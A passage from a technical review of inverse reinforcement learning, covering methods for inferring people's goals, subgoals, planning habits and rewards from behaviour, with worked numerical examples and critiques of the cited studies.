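This causes trouble when the program predicts what the agent will do in a new state. The paper's rule is to choose the most probable group for that state after summing over the possible actions. But the action probabilities add up to 1 under every subgoal, so the sum removes all information about the state and leaves only the group sizes. Taken literally, the rule predicts movement towards the subgoal with the most recorded actions, wherever the agent is. Michini and How also suggest following the subgoals as waypoints in their recorded order, which works for repeating a route but not for adapting it. *Inverse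 Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) builds on their method and likewise criticises it for not learning how the subgoals are related and for having no policy that generalises the demonstrator's strategy.

### What people infer from a detour

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, group whole recordings and give each group an ordered list of subgoals instead of a single subgoal. A worker who follows the list [2, 8] heads for item 2, then for item 8, and then for her destination. Each step has a reward of −2, and reaching the destination has a reward of 100. The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, each computed for the subgoal the worker is pursuing at that point. A path that misses a listed subgoal or reaches the subgoals in the wrong order has probability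 zero.

The team compared the model with human judgements in a simulated warehouse with nine items in three rows. Each job had a destination and one or two lists of items to deliver there, with at most one item from each row. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps. The 29 participants saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs, then said how many lists the job had and which items were on them.

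The team correlated the share of participants who chose each list with the probability that each model gave it:

| Model | Correlation with participants |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet process over lists | 0.973 |
| Same planning model, but each path considered separately | 0.644 |
| Every item that the worker picked up was intended | 0.495 |
| Share of paths that contain the list | 0.267 |

In one job, every path included item 5, always along with other items. People and the Dirichlet process model inferred that item 5 was the whole list, because workers kept leaving the shortest route to reach it. The other models added lists that the data did not require. In another job, every path was an efficient route to the destination. People and the Dirichlet process model still inferred the two lists, [1] and [3], because those items appeared too often to be a coincidence. The model can therefore use repetition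 as evidence when there are no detours, whereas Chou and colleagues' method can learn a rule from a demonstration only if following the rule makes the behaviour less efficient.

The figure of 0.973 is less impressive than it looks. Three rows of three items allow 63 possible lists, and no job had more than two, so most of the comparisons concern lists that nearly everyone could reject. The participants had also learned warehouse rules in training that closely match the model's assumptions. The gap between the models is better evidence, since all four were tested on the same easy cases.

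The choice of α also mattered. Nakahashi and colleagues set it to 0.015, which gives a 96 per cent prior probability that all eight paths come from one list. With α = 1, that probability would be 12.5 per cent. The paper does not explain why they chose this value, and if they tuned α to the participants' answers, some of the model's fit to those answers comes from the tuning.

In a second experiment, a simulated helper watched past deliveries and then tried to fetch an item for a worker in the middle of a delivery. With the Dirichlet process model, the helper scored almost as well as one that knew the true lists, even after watching only a few deliveries. The help based on the other models varied much more from one set of deliveries to the next.

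In the model, the choice among lists depends only on how often each list has come up before. Nakahashi and colleagues point out that this is a simplification, since real workers would probably favour lists they can complete efficiently.

### Cutting where the motion changes

A program can also divide a demonstration before considering goals. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) does this for physical tasks in which a new step usually brings a new kind of motion. It models each demonstration as a series of segments. Within a segment, the next position is roughly a linear function of the current one, and the program makes a cut wherever that function changes. It then clusters cuts that fall at similar places and times across demonstrations, and treats each cluster as a subgoal.

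Once the subgoals are fixed, the program adds to the state a record of which ones the agent has reached, so that the reward can depend on progress through the task, as it does in a reward machine. It then applies maximum-entropy IRL, which returns one reward function and assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward.

One test was parallel parking, where the car first pulls up beside the space and then backs in. Agents trained on these rewards reached an 80 per cent success rate in 32 per cent fewer steps than agents trained on rewards from maximum-entropy IRL without the cuts. When the car could not observe its own velocity, only agents trained on rewards from the method with cuts reached that rate. At the same position, the car may need to move forward if it has not yet pulled up beside the space and backward if it has, and the record of progress distinguishes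 the two situations.

Krishnan and colleagues use some Bayesian methods in the segmentation, choosing the number of motion types and subgoals with Dirichlet process mixtures. Unlike Michini and How, they make the cuts before learning the rewards, so the rewards cannot change the cuts. If a host laid a plate and then a bowl with the same sweep of the arm, the program would find no boundary between the two actions. It might also place a subgoal beside a chair if the chair made everyone swerve at the same spot.

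### Goals that last for a while

A person who starts fetching plates will probably still be fetching plates a second later. The restaurant process cannot represent this, because the prior probability it gives a grouping does not depend on the order of the actions. For ten actions, five for goal A and five for goal B, it gives the same probability to five As followed by five Bs as to strict alternation.

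Suppose instead that the person keeps her current goal with probability 0.95 at each step and otherwise switches to the other one. Five As followed by five Bs then require eight stays and one switch, while alternating between A and B requires nine switches. The first sequence is now (0.95/0.05)⁸, or about 17 billion, times as probable as the second.

Without such persistence, Dirichlet process mixtures often create redundant goals and switch rapidly among them, according to earlier work cited in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023). The paper also describes a 2014 method by Surana and Srivastava that allows an unlimited number of goals and gives extra probability to keeping the current one, but the computation can be too heavy even for environments of moderate size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally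 Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) also lets several reward functions generate one recording. According to Zhu and colleagues, this method avoids the heavy Bayesian computation but works only in environments with a special mathematical structure.

Zhu and colleagues' method requires the researcher to choose the number of goals, which they call intentions. Each intention has a reward function, and a table gives the probability of moving from any intention to any other at each step. The program alternates between using the current rewards and table to estimate how likely each step is to belong to each intention, and using those estimates to refit the rewards and table. It refits the rewards by solving linear equations that relate them to the logarithms of the action probabilities.

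#### Mice in a maze

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to recordings of two groups of ten mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions and one water source. One group was short of water. They chose the number of intentions with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with better fit and worsens with extra parameters. The score was best with two intentions for each group.

In the thirsty group, one intention led the mice straight to the water and the other led them back to the entrance. These mice usually started with the water intention and rarely returned to it after switching. In the group with enough water, one intention kept the mice wandering through the maze and the other again led them to the entrance.

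The researchers named these intentions "thirsty", "exploring" and "tired". The rewards show only where a mouse tends to go, and a mouse that heads for the entrance after drinking may not be tired. The model uses the same switching probabilities everywhere in the maze, so a mouse is as likely to turn back halfway to the water as just after drinking. An automaton with stages could make the switch depend on the mouse having drunk.

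In another task, nine mice chose between two spouts, and the water changed sides after a mouse had performed well for a while. Here the criterion supported two or three intentions about equally, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because the result made more biological sense. They argue that researchers should be free to decide how finely to divide behaviour. The three intentions did correspond to different levels of success:

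| Intention | Behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stay after a reward, switch after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stay after a reward, choose at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switch sides whatever happened last time | 56% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals' intentions change in steps rather than smoothly. Their evidence is that their method predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL, an approach by Ashwood and colleagues in which the weights on several goals change gradually. However, some of this advantage comes from estimating rewards better, because in a simulated grid their method did better even when both methods had only one intention and neither could represent a switch. The simulated agent also changed its intention in steps, which suited their method. The results from thirsty mice support the claim more strongly, because adding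 intentions improved their method's predictions much more than those of dynamic IRL.

### Borrowing information from other people

When the data come from many people, the observer could infer each person's reward function separately, but the estimate for anyone with a single recording would be very uncertain. Merging all the recordings would give a precise estimate of a reward function that may fit nobody. Partial pooling lies between the two. This is the hierarchical model of the ten hosts, in which the observer infers each host's preferences together with the distribution they come from.

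Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) developed this approach for IRL in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. Each demonstration has its own reward function. In one version, a reward function divides a total of 1 among the states, and a Dirichlet distribution describes how the division varies. Unlike a Dirichlet process, this distribution does not group people, so no two demonstrations have to share a reward function. The demonstrators in this version are Boltzmann-rational, and the method also infers β.

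Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the Boltzmann formula hard to justify, so they also offer a version without it. The observer first infers the demonstrator's policy, then favours reward functions under which that policy is close to optimal, using a prior on how much value a demonstrator is likely to lose compared with the optimal policy.

The Boltzmann version was tested on 20 simulated tasks. A model that assumed one reward function for all the demonstrations found better policies than the demonstrators' own, but its results slowly got worse as it received more demonstrations. The partially pooled model did better, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. The simulator drew the tasks from the kind of hierarchical distribution that the partially pooled model assumes, so the test shows the benefit of pooling when that assumption is right.

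#### An unusual host

A simplified example shows both the benefit and the risk. Let a host's weight be how much more she values wiping the table first than laying the plate first. The weight is negative if she prefers to lay the plate first. Across the population, the weights have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Each evening gives the observer an estimate of a host's weight, with an error variance of 4.

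If the observer assumes that both the weights and the errors follow normal distributions, her best estimate after n evenings is a weighted average. The host's own data get a weight of n / (n + 4), and the population average gets the rest. Suppose a host's true weight is −1 and her own evenings also average exactly −1:

| Evenings observed | Weight on her own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
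| 1 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.80 | −0.4 |

For the first seven evenings, the observer believes that this host likes to wipe first, although all the evidence about her suggests the opposite.

After one evening, pooling still reduces the expected squared error for a randomly chosen host from 4 to 0.8. For a host whose weight differs from the average by d, the expected squared error with pooling is 0.16 + 0.64d², so pooling increases the error for hosts more than about 2.4 from the average. The host in the table is 3 away, and her expected squared error rises from 4 to 5.9.

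Under a normal distribution, only about one host in 740 would have a weight of −1 or less. But in another population with the same average and variance, one host in 20 could have a weight of −1 while the others vary around 2.16 with a standard deviation of 0.74. An observer who fits a single normal distribution to this second population would learn the correct average and variance but would treat the minority as extreme cases of the majority.

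A mixture can give the minority its own group. Suppose the observer has already found a group of 19 hosts with a weight of 2.16 and a group of one with a weight of −1, and treats everyone within a group as identical. A new host arrives whose evenings average −1. After one evening, the odds still favour the majority group by 5.5 to 1, because it is 19 times as large. After three evenings, they favour the minority group by about 2.2 to 1. The mixture corrects its estimate sooner than the single normal distribution does, but until then it assigns her the majority's preference in full. It can make this correction only if it has already separated the minority from the majority, which is difficult when the data include few minority members.

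### Sorting people into groups

Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), applied the restaurant process to whole recordings. Each recording has one reward function throughout, and recordings in the same group share it. For a new recording, the prior assigns each existing group a probability proportional to its size and leaves some probability for a new reward function.

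One of their tests used three simulated drivers on a three-lane road. One drove fast in the left lane, another drove fast in the right lane, and the last drove slowly and preferred to hit other cars. The program received three recordings from each driver without knowing who had made them. The table gives the average value lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one:

| Method | Groups found | Loss, original recordings | Loss, new recordings |
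|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL on each recording separately | None | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Earlier clustering method, at most three groups | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| Earlier clustering method, at most six groups | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The earlier method, by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, needs an upper limit on the number of groups. It did worst when that limit equalled the true number of goals, because it often got stuck in a poor grouping and had no spare groups to help it recover. Being able to create and remove groups during the search was therefore more useful than knowing the true number of goals.

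Choi and Kim also recorded three runs of the game *Mario Bros* from each of four players. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the last player ignored both and hurried to the end. The program sorted the runs into five groups. It split the enemy killer's runs between two groups and put one of the coin collector's runs with the expert's.

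That last mistake reversed one of the player's preferences. The reward for killing an enemy was 1.00 in the expert group but −0.81 in the coin collector's own group. An observer with only that run would have concluded that the player enjoyed killing enemies. Group size explains little of the mistake, since the expert had three runs and the coin collector had two others. The run must have looked much like expert play, or the random search had not yet found a better grouping.

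#### When the average suits nobody

If a new recording could belong to several groups, Choi and Kim estimate its reward function by averaging over those groups. The result can be a goal that none of the groups has. For example, if a host's weight is equally likely to be 3 or −3, the estimate is 0, which describes someone who doesn't care about the order.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2014) shows that the problem can arise even with a single demonstrator. In its example, five states are arranged in a row with a large reward at the right end. The demonstrator follows the best policy, which is to keep trying to move right in every state. The reward function with the highest posterior probability reproduces this behaviour, but the best policy under the posterior average is to stay at the left end, even though the prior was centred on the true rewards.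 Ramachandran and Amir's result that the average minimises the expected loss still holds, but a policy can minimise that loss without matching what the demonstrator did. Choi and Kim therefore prefer the most probable reward function.

### Twenty taxi drivers with one set of preferences

The same paper adds two layers to Bayesian IRL. The program infers β from the data instead of fixing it. It also infers the average and spread of the prior for each reward weight, so a poor initial guess has less effect on the result. In simulated grids with optimal demonstrators, the program correctly raised β far above its default value of 1, and the rewards it inferred led to better policies than the rewards inferred by ordinary Bayesian IRL.

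Choi and Kim then used GPS records of 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis, covering 4,335 miles. They represented the city as 20,518 road segments. The reward for taking a segment depended on features such as its speed limit, its number of lanes and the angle of the turn. Given a destination, the program had to predict the driver's turns and roads on trips not used in training.

The hierarchical method made the best predictions, followed by ordinary Bayesian IRL. Both did better than maximum-entropy IRL and than assuming drivers take the shortest route. A simple rule that set rewards by how often each feature appeared in the training trips also beat maximum-entropy IRL, which suggests that a few road features explain much of the drivers' behaviour.

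The model is hierarchical, but all 20 drivers share one set of reward weights, so for the same trip the program predicts the same route for a driver who avoids highways as for one who prefers them. The improvement over ordinary Bayesian IRL comes from fitting β and the prior to the whole fleet. To represent individual drivers, the model would need another layer in which each driver's weights vary around the fleet's average.

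## What if the hierarchy is in how people plan, not in what they want?

Suppose a taxi driver heading for the station always goes past her old workplace, although there is a shorter route. She may like that road, or she may know the way to work by heart and find it easy to continue to the station from there. A learner that assumes she weighed every turn can only explain the detour through her reward function, so it infers that she likes the road. A navigation program built on that reward would keep sending her past the workplace, even if she would prefer the shorter route.

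Cundy and Filan use a similar example to introduce Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning (BIHRL), which extends Bayesian IRL to people who plan with familiar skills instead of single steps.

### Why a detour can be the better plan

Each of these skills, or options, has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the driver can start it
- a policy, which gives her actions while the option is running
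- a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

"Drive to work" might start anywhere in town, follow her usual roads and end at the workplace. A single action, such as turning left, counts as an option that ends after one step, so a plan can mix skills with single actions.

In the model, the driver chooses option o in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, o)). Ordinary Bayesian IRL usually computes Q as if she will act optimally after the current choice. Cundy and Filan compute it as if she will keep making mistakes at the same rate and allows for this when she plans. Within an option, she makes fewer mistakes or none, because the option is a well-practised skill.

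An invented example shows how this can lead to a detour. The short road to the station has four junctions. At each, the right turn takes one minute, while a wrong turn takes two and brings her back to the same junction. With β = 0.5, she turns correctly 78 per cent of the time and needs 1.56 minutes per junction on average, so the short road takes her 6.2 minutes instead of four. She never makes a mistake on the four-minute drive to work, and the road from work to the station has only one such junction, so going via work takes her 5.6 minutes on average. The detour is the better plan for her, although it would take a perfect navigator a minute longer than the short road.

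### Adding up the possible explanations

An observer sees the driver's turns but not the options behind them. The likelihood therefore has to include every sequence of options that could have produced the turns:

P(actions | θ) = Σᵢ P(actions | sequence i) × P(sequence i | θ),

where θ is the reward function. The second factor multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of the options in the sequence. The first is below 1 if an option can lead to different actions on different occasions.

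Suppose the observer records four steps that end at the workplace. At each point on this road, the driver starts "drive to work" with probability 0.5 and takes the next step as a single action with probability 0.2. The option always follows the same road. There are five explanations:

| What the driver chose | Probability |
|---|---|
| The option at the start | 0.5 |
| One single step, then the option | 0.1 |
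| Two single steps, then the option | 0.02 |
| Three single steps, then the option | 0.004 |
| Four single steps | 0.0016 |

The total is about 0.63, and four fifths of it comes from the first row. A planner without options would have to make four separate choices in favour of the detour, and the observer would have to explain each one.

Cundy and Filan's program finds the explanations by working through the recording from the beginning. At each state, it looks for options that could have started there and produced the next part of the recording. It adds each one to the end of every sequence that reaches the state, multiplies the probabilities, and stores the longer sequences at the state where the option ends.

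The number of possible option sequences can grow exponentially with the number of landmarks. If a route passes m landmarks, and the driver could have started an option towards each from n different states, there are n^m sequences. With five starting states per landmark, three landmarks give 125 sequences and ten give almost ten million.

The program could compute the likelihood without this list. In the model, the driver's next choice depends only on where she is, so the program could add up the probabilities of all the sequences that reach a state and keep only the total. The number of calculations would then grow no faster than the number of options times the square of the recording's length.

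This shortcut does not help with the other source of exponential growth, which is that the observer may not know what options the driver has. On a grid with 25 cells and four moves, there are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies that could serve as options, and she could have any set of them. (The paper's formula swaps the numbers of states and actions, which would give only about 390,000.)

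### A simulated taxi driver

Cundy and Filan first tested the method on a five-by-five grid with four landmarks. A taxi driver collects a passenger at one landmark and delivers them to another. The reward is −1 for each move, −10 for a failed attempt to collect or drop off the passenger, and +20 for a successful delivery. Up to five cells carry no penalty for entry, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver enjoys them. The observer has to infer which cells these are.

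The reported figure of about 6.7 million possible reward functions counts different orderings of the same cells as different rewards. There are 68,406 distinct sets of free cells.

The simulated driver had options for reaching two cells beside landmarks. When the program was given these options, it kept assigning a high probability to the true reward as it processed up to five trips. Ordinary Bayesian IRL assigned the true reward a lower probability with each trip. More data from the same driver would not have corrected this error, because it came from the method's model of how she planned.

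In a harder test, the program was not given the options. Its prior gave equal probability to every set of up to three options, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five trips, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

The comparison shows how much a wrong planning model can impair reward inference, but it doesn't show that people plan with options. The simulated driver chose exactly as BIHRL assumes, and the reported probabilities are for the true value of β, 0.8. The prior also allowed only about 700 sets of options. A real driver's skills could include routes to any place in a city, and Cundy and Filan note that their search method would not scale to a much larger range of options.

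### Finding a way through Wikipedia

Their second test used records of people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The program had to predict a player's target from the first few clicks. It chose between the true target and a random article equally far from the player's current page, so guessing would be right half the time.

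Cundy and Filan modelled the player as having options for reaching the articles that appeared most often in the training games, such as "United States" and "Europe". The model fitted the games best with about 150 options. It then describes a player who can navigate well to these familiar topics and makes many more mistakes elsewhere.

Adding the options raised average accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent. That was about as accurate as an earlier method that compared the text of the articles, but less accurate than the best method based on hand-crafted features.

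Adding options improved the model's fit to the players' paths more than its predictions of their targets. The options halved the negative log likelihood, so a path with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model without options would typically have a probability of about 1 in 100 with them. Prediction accuracy may have improved less because a player might go through "United States" on the way to many different targets, so a familiar route reveals little about where she is going.

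Unlike the taxi data, these records came from real people, but the program only had to infer a destination, not a full reward function, because every click had a reward of −1 and the target had a reward of 20. Cundy and Filan also left out games in which the player used the back button, which removed many of the visible mistakes. Players may also click on "United States" just because it has many links, so a step-by-step planner with a preference for well-connected articles might have predicted their targets just as well. Cundy and Filan didn't test one.

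### Evidence that people plan in hierarchies

An experiment could show that a detour can come from planning alone by giving people the same destination but different experience of the map. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, did this with a virtual subway. Participants could see only the current station and its neighbours. They practised trips that encouraged them to group certain stations together, then started a new trip.

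In the first experiment, the new trip had two equally short routes, and 58 of 87 people set off on the one that passed through fewer groups. In the second, one route was longer, and 53 of the 78 people whose practice favoured unhelpful groups set off on it. People who had practised random trips, or trips that favoured helpful groups, did not show this preference.

The groups had the same destination and the same flat payment, so a difference in goals is unlikely to explain the result. An IRL program that saw only the new trip would have to infer that those 53 people liked something on the longer route. But the experimenters stopped the trip after the first move, so we don't know how many people would have completed the detour. The experiment supports the general idea that people plan by groups of places, but not BIHRL's particular model of options.

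Earlier experiments had suggested that people organise a map around its bottlenecks, the places that connect one region to another. In Solway, Diuk and colleagues' *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), 40 people learned which locations in a small town were next to each other, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop to help with their deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, they chose the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as the others. The bottlenecks were the best places for the stop, so the result shows that people had learned the layout, but not necessarily that they used it to plan in stages.

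A test with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, comes closer to showing how people plan. Solway and colleagues gave 35 people problems with two equally short solutions, one that crossed a single boundary between regions of the puzzle and one that crossed two. Seventeen people used the one-boundary solution more often, and seven used the two-boundary solution more often. The preference for crossing fewer boundaries fits hierarchical planning, although many people did not show it.

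*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals to save effort in planning. Someone going from work to the post office might first head for a familiar café, because the two shorter routes are easier to plan than the whole journey. In this theory, a good set of subgoals minimises the length of the route plus the time it takes to plan it.

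They tested this with 806 people on 30 different networks of eight locations. After practising, the participants said which location they would visit on the way to a destination or set as a subgoal. The theory predicted their answers better than the theories of Solway and Tomov. A simple measure called betweenness centrality, which counts how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations, predicted them even better.

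Participants' stated subgoals were less closely related to the routes they had taken. When a trip had several equally short routes, participants had taken one through their stated subgoal 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Correa and colleagues point out that they measured routes and subgoals at different times, which may have weakened the connection. They had also told participants that setting subgoals might help, so the study is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they use any.

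Not all studies find a strong hierarchy. *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* (2008) found that a structure of overall goals and subgoals was not a dominant feature of the route plans subjects reported, although some subjects first chose the region containing the destination and then planned a route to it. A model for inferring rewards should therefore allow people to plan step by step as well as in larger units.

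The experiments could also make the search for options easier. In the taxi test, the prior treated 16 nearby cells as equally likely destinations. A better prior might favour places that lie on many of a person's usual routes. This prior would need to depend on each person's travel history, since Tomov and colleagues' participants learned different groupings of the same map.

### Can a program learn how someone plans?

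Hierarchical planning is only one way people depart from the usual model. They also overvalue immediate rewards, misjudge risks and fail to look far enough ahead. Choosing the wrong explanation can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Rohin Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer that attributes this to a strong preference for immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night.

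Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planning process from data instead. They used a value iteration network, a neural network structured like a standard algorithm for solving MDPs. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained the network until its policies matched the demonstrator's. To infer an unknown reward, they then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched the observed one.

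Many combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour, so the method needs extra assumptions. It assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. It also needs either some tasks where the demonstrator's reward is known or a demonstrator who is close to optimal. If some rewards are known, the method learns the planner from those tasks. If it relies on a near-optimal demonstrator instead, it first trains the planner network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

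The experiments used 12 simulated demonstrators on random 14 × 14 grids. Six chose the best action according to their own plan. One of these planned optimally, two discounted future rewards inconsistently, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the risk of slipping. The other six planned in the same ways but chose actions with Boltzmann noise.

The program received 8,000 policies. In the version with known rewards, it used 7,000 to train the planner and inferred the reward for the remaining 1,000. Rohin Shah and colleagues then computed the best policy for each inferred reward and measured how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results for the two sets of demonstrators gives:

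| Planner used to infer the reward | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational agents | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planning algorithm | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave better average results than assuming either standard model. When no rewards were known, leaving out the initial training on optimal agents reduced the average from 86.4 to 2.6.

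Rohin Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using a neural network as the planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact algorithm scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planner with known rewards scored 86.9. The full results in the table are more mixed. The exact algorithm did better for all six demonstrators without noise, including those with systematic biases, but it often failed badly for the noisy ones. Overall, across the 12 demonstrators, the learned planners did much better.

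The table has no result for an exact planner designed for Boltzmann noise, which would be closer to ordinary Bayesian IRL. It therefore doesn't show whether learning the planner would beat that method on noisy demonstrators.

None of the 12 demonstrators planned with options, and the assumption that people plan in the same way in similar environments could fail for people who do. The driver's habit of going through her workplace, for example, is specific to her city. A program that learned her habits could use them to interpret her other trips in that city, but they would be of little use after she moved. To learn these habits, the program would need trips whose purpose it already knew, such as those where a passenger had asked for the quickest route.

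The Wikispeedia test used data of this kind. Cundy and Filan knew the target of every training game and used those games to choose the number of options and the value of β. They then applied both to games whose targets the program had to predict.

#### Predicting rewards directly

If examples with known rewards are available, a program may not need to learn a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises several recordings of a task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The network learns by reducing the squared difference between predicted and true rewards.

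They report near-ceiling performance on Rohin Shah and colleagues' benchmark. This suggests much of the performance lost in 2019 was due to the neural planner, not to learning about behaviour from data. Their method also worked on simulated robot tasks with poor demonstrations, and in principle it can learn from gestures, which are not attempts to carry out the task.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under standard assumptions, the method is as accurate as Bayesian inference can be. With squared error, the best prediction is the average reward given the behaviour. The method can therefore produce a compromise like the one in the earlier example, where the host's weight was equally likely to be 3 or −3 and the average was 0.

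The proof also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. A network trained on drivers who know their city well might infer the wrong goal from a newcomer's detours. Training also needs the true rewards, which are hard to obtain for many human goals. An experimenter can tell participants where to go, but cannot easily label how much a host cares about a clean table.

### Options and limited foresight in neural methods

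Neural methods have brought options to larger control problems. In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) learn a two-level policy from expert recordings that don't label the separate skills. The upper level chooses an option based on the current state and the previous option, and the lower level chooses an action based on the state and the current option. Training alternates between estimating which options the expert was using and improving both levels.

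It also learns a reward with a discriminator similar to Zhou and Li's. Chen and colleagues define this reward on states and actions that include the options. The program could therefore give a high reward to the choice of a familiar route itself, which would again confuse the driver's habit with her preference. This matters little for their purpose, which is to make simulated robots imitate an expert. BIHRL separates habit from preference by assuming that the reward depends only on what happens in the environment.

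*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) allows for hierarchy in both the goal and the planning. It infers the goal as a short Python program, which can express subgoals, ordering conventions and physical constraints. To judge a candidate program, it considers how a planner with limited abilities would carry it out, both in choosing steps and in working out detailed movements.

People may also plan only a short way ahead, and how far they look can change from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this with several policies that share one reward function. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of future steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. Another network weights the policies differently in each situation.

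They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. In episodes not used to fit the method, the action it rated most probable matched the person's 64.7 per cent of the time in the first task and 71.8 per cent in the second. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight scored 54.9 and 62.9 per cent.

The network that sets the weights learns directly from people's actions, so some of the gain may come from the extra flexibility of mixing several policies. Kim and colleagues also found that the shared reward was consistent with the one the standard method inferred. In these two tasks, the better model of planning seems to have improved predictions of people's actions more than it changed conclusions about what they wanted.

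## Which objectives can behaviour not tell apart?

An objective is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. In the earlier example, the observer was 95 per cent sure after three evenings that the host wanted a clean table, and more evenings would have removed the remaining doubt. But if two objectives predict exactly the same choices, the observer cannot tell them apart from any number of evenings.

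*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes unlimited observation time, to set aside the problem of scarce data. If the person keeps returning to every state, counting her choices gives the exact probability of each action in each state (her policy), and counting the results gives the transition probabilities. The remaining question is which reward functions would produce that policy. If several would, the recordings are equally probable under all of them, so no estimation method can tell them apart, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains.

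### Changes that leave no trace

If the observer assumes only that a person acts optimally, any constant reward fits any behaviour, including Ng and Russell's reward of zero. Cao and colleagues note that if the person has a single best action in each state, any positive reward for that action and zero for the rest also fits.

The Boltzmann model rules out most of these, because it also predicts how often people make mistakes. Someone with a constant reward would choose at random, so a host who wipes first on 73 per cent of evenings must have some other reward. But even under this model, three kinds of change to the reward have no effect on predicted behaviour.

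Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, as long as the process never ends. If laying the plate ended the task, an extra reward of 1 per step would give the host a reason to delay.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c and dividing β by c also leaves behaviour unchanged, since (β/c) × Q(s, a, cR) = β × Q(s, a, R). A demonstrator with strong preferences who makes many mistakes can therefore behave exactly like one with weak preferences who makes few. When Choi and Kim's program raised β for an accurate demonstrator, only its priors kept it from enlarging the rewards instead.

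The third change is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole execution, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at each later step. Every plan from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount. In a task that ends, this requires Φ to be zero in the final state. Adding a constant to every reward in an endless process is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

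### All the rewards behind one policy

Cao and colleagues found a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy. They use a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the agent maximises her reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices, a measure of how random they are. Here λ plays the role of 1/β. If π(a | s) is the observed policy and T(s′ | s, a) the probability of reaching s′, then

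f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The function v gives the value of each state. Behaviour does not restrict v, because for any v the formula gives exactly one reward function f, and that f leads to the observed policy. With n states, the observer can therefore choose n numbers freely.

Suppose a host moves between a kitchen and a dining room. At each step, she can stay where she is or go through the door. Her discount factor is 0.5 and λ is 1. In both rooms, she picks the action that puts her in the dining room with probability 0.731. If v is 2.63 in both rooms, the reward for going from the kitchen to the dining room is −0.31 + 2.63 − 0.5 × 2.63, or 1. Other values of v for the dining room give the other rows of this table:

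| What earns a reward | Kitchen: stay | Kitchen: go | Dining room: stay | Dining room: go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a step in the dining room | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting a step in the dining room | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Entering, with a fine for leaving | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
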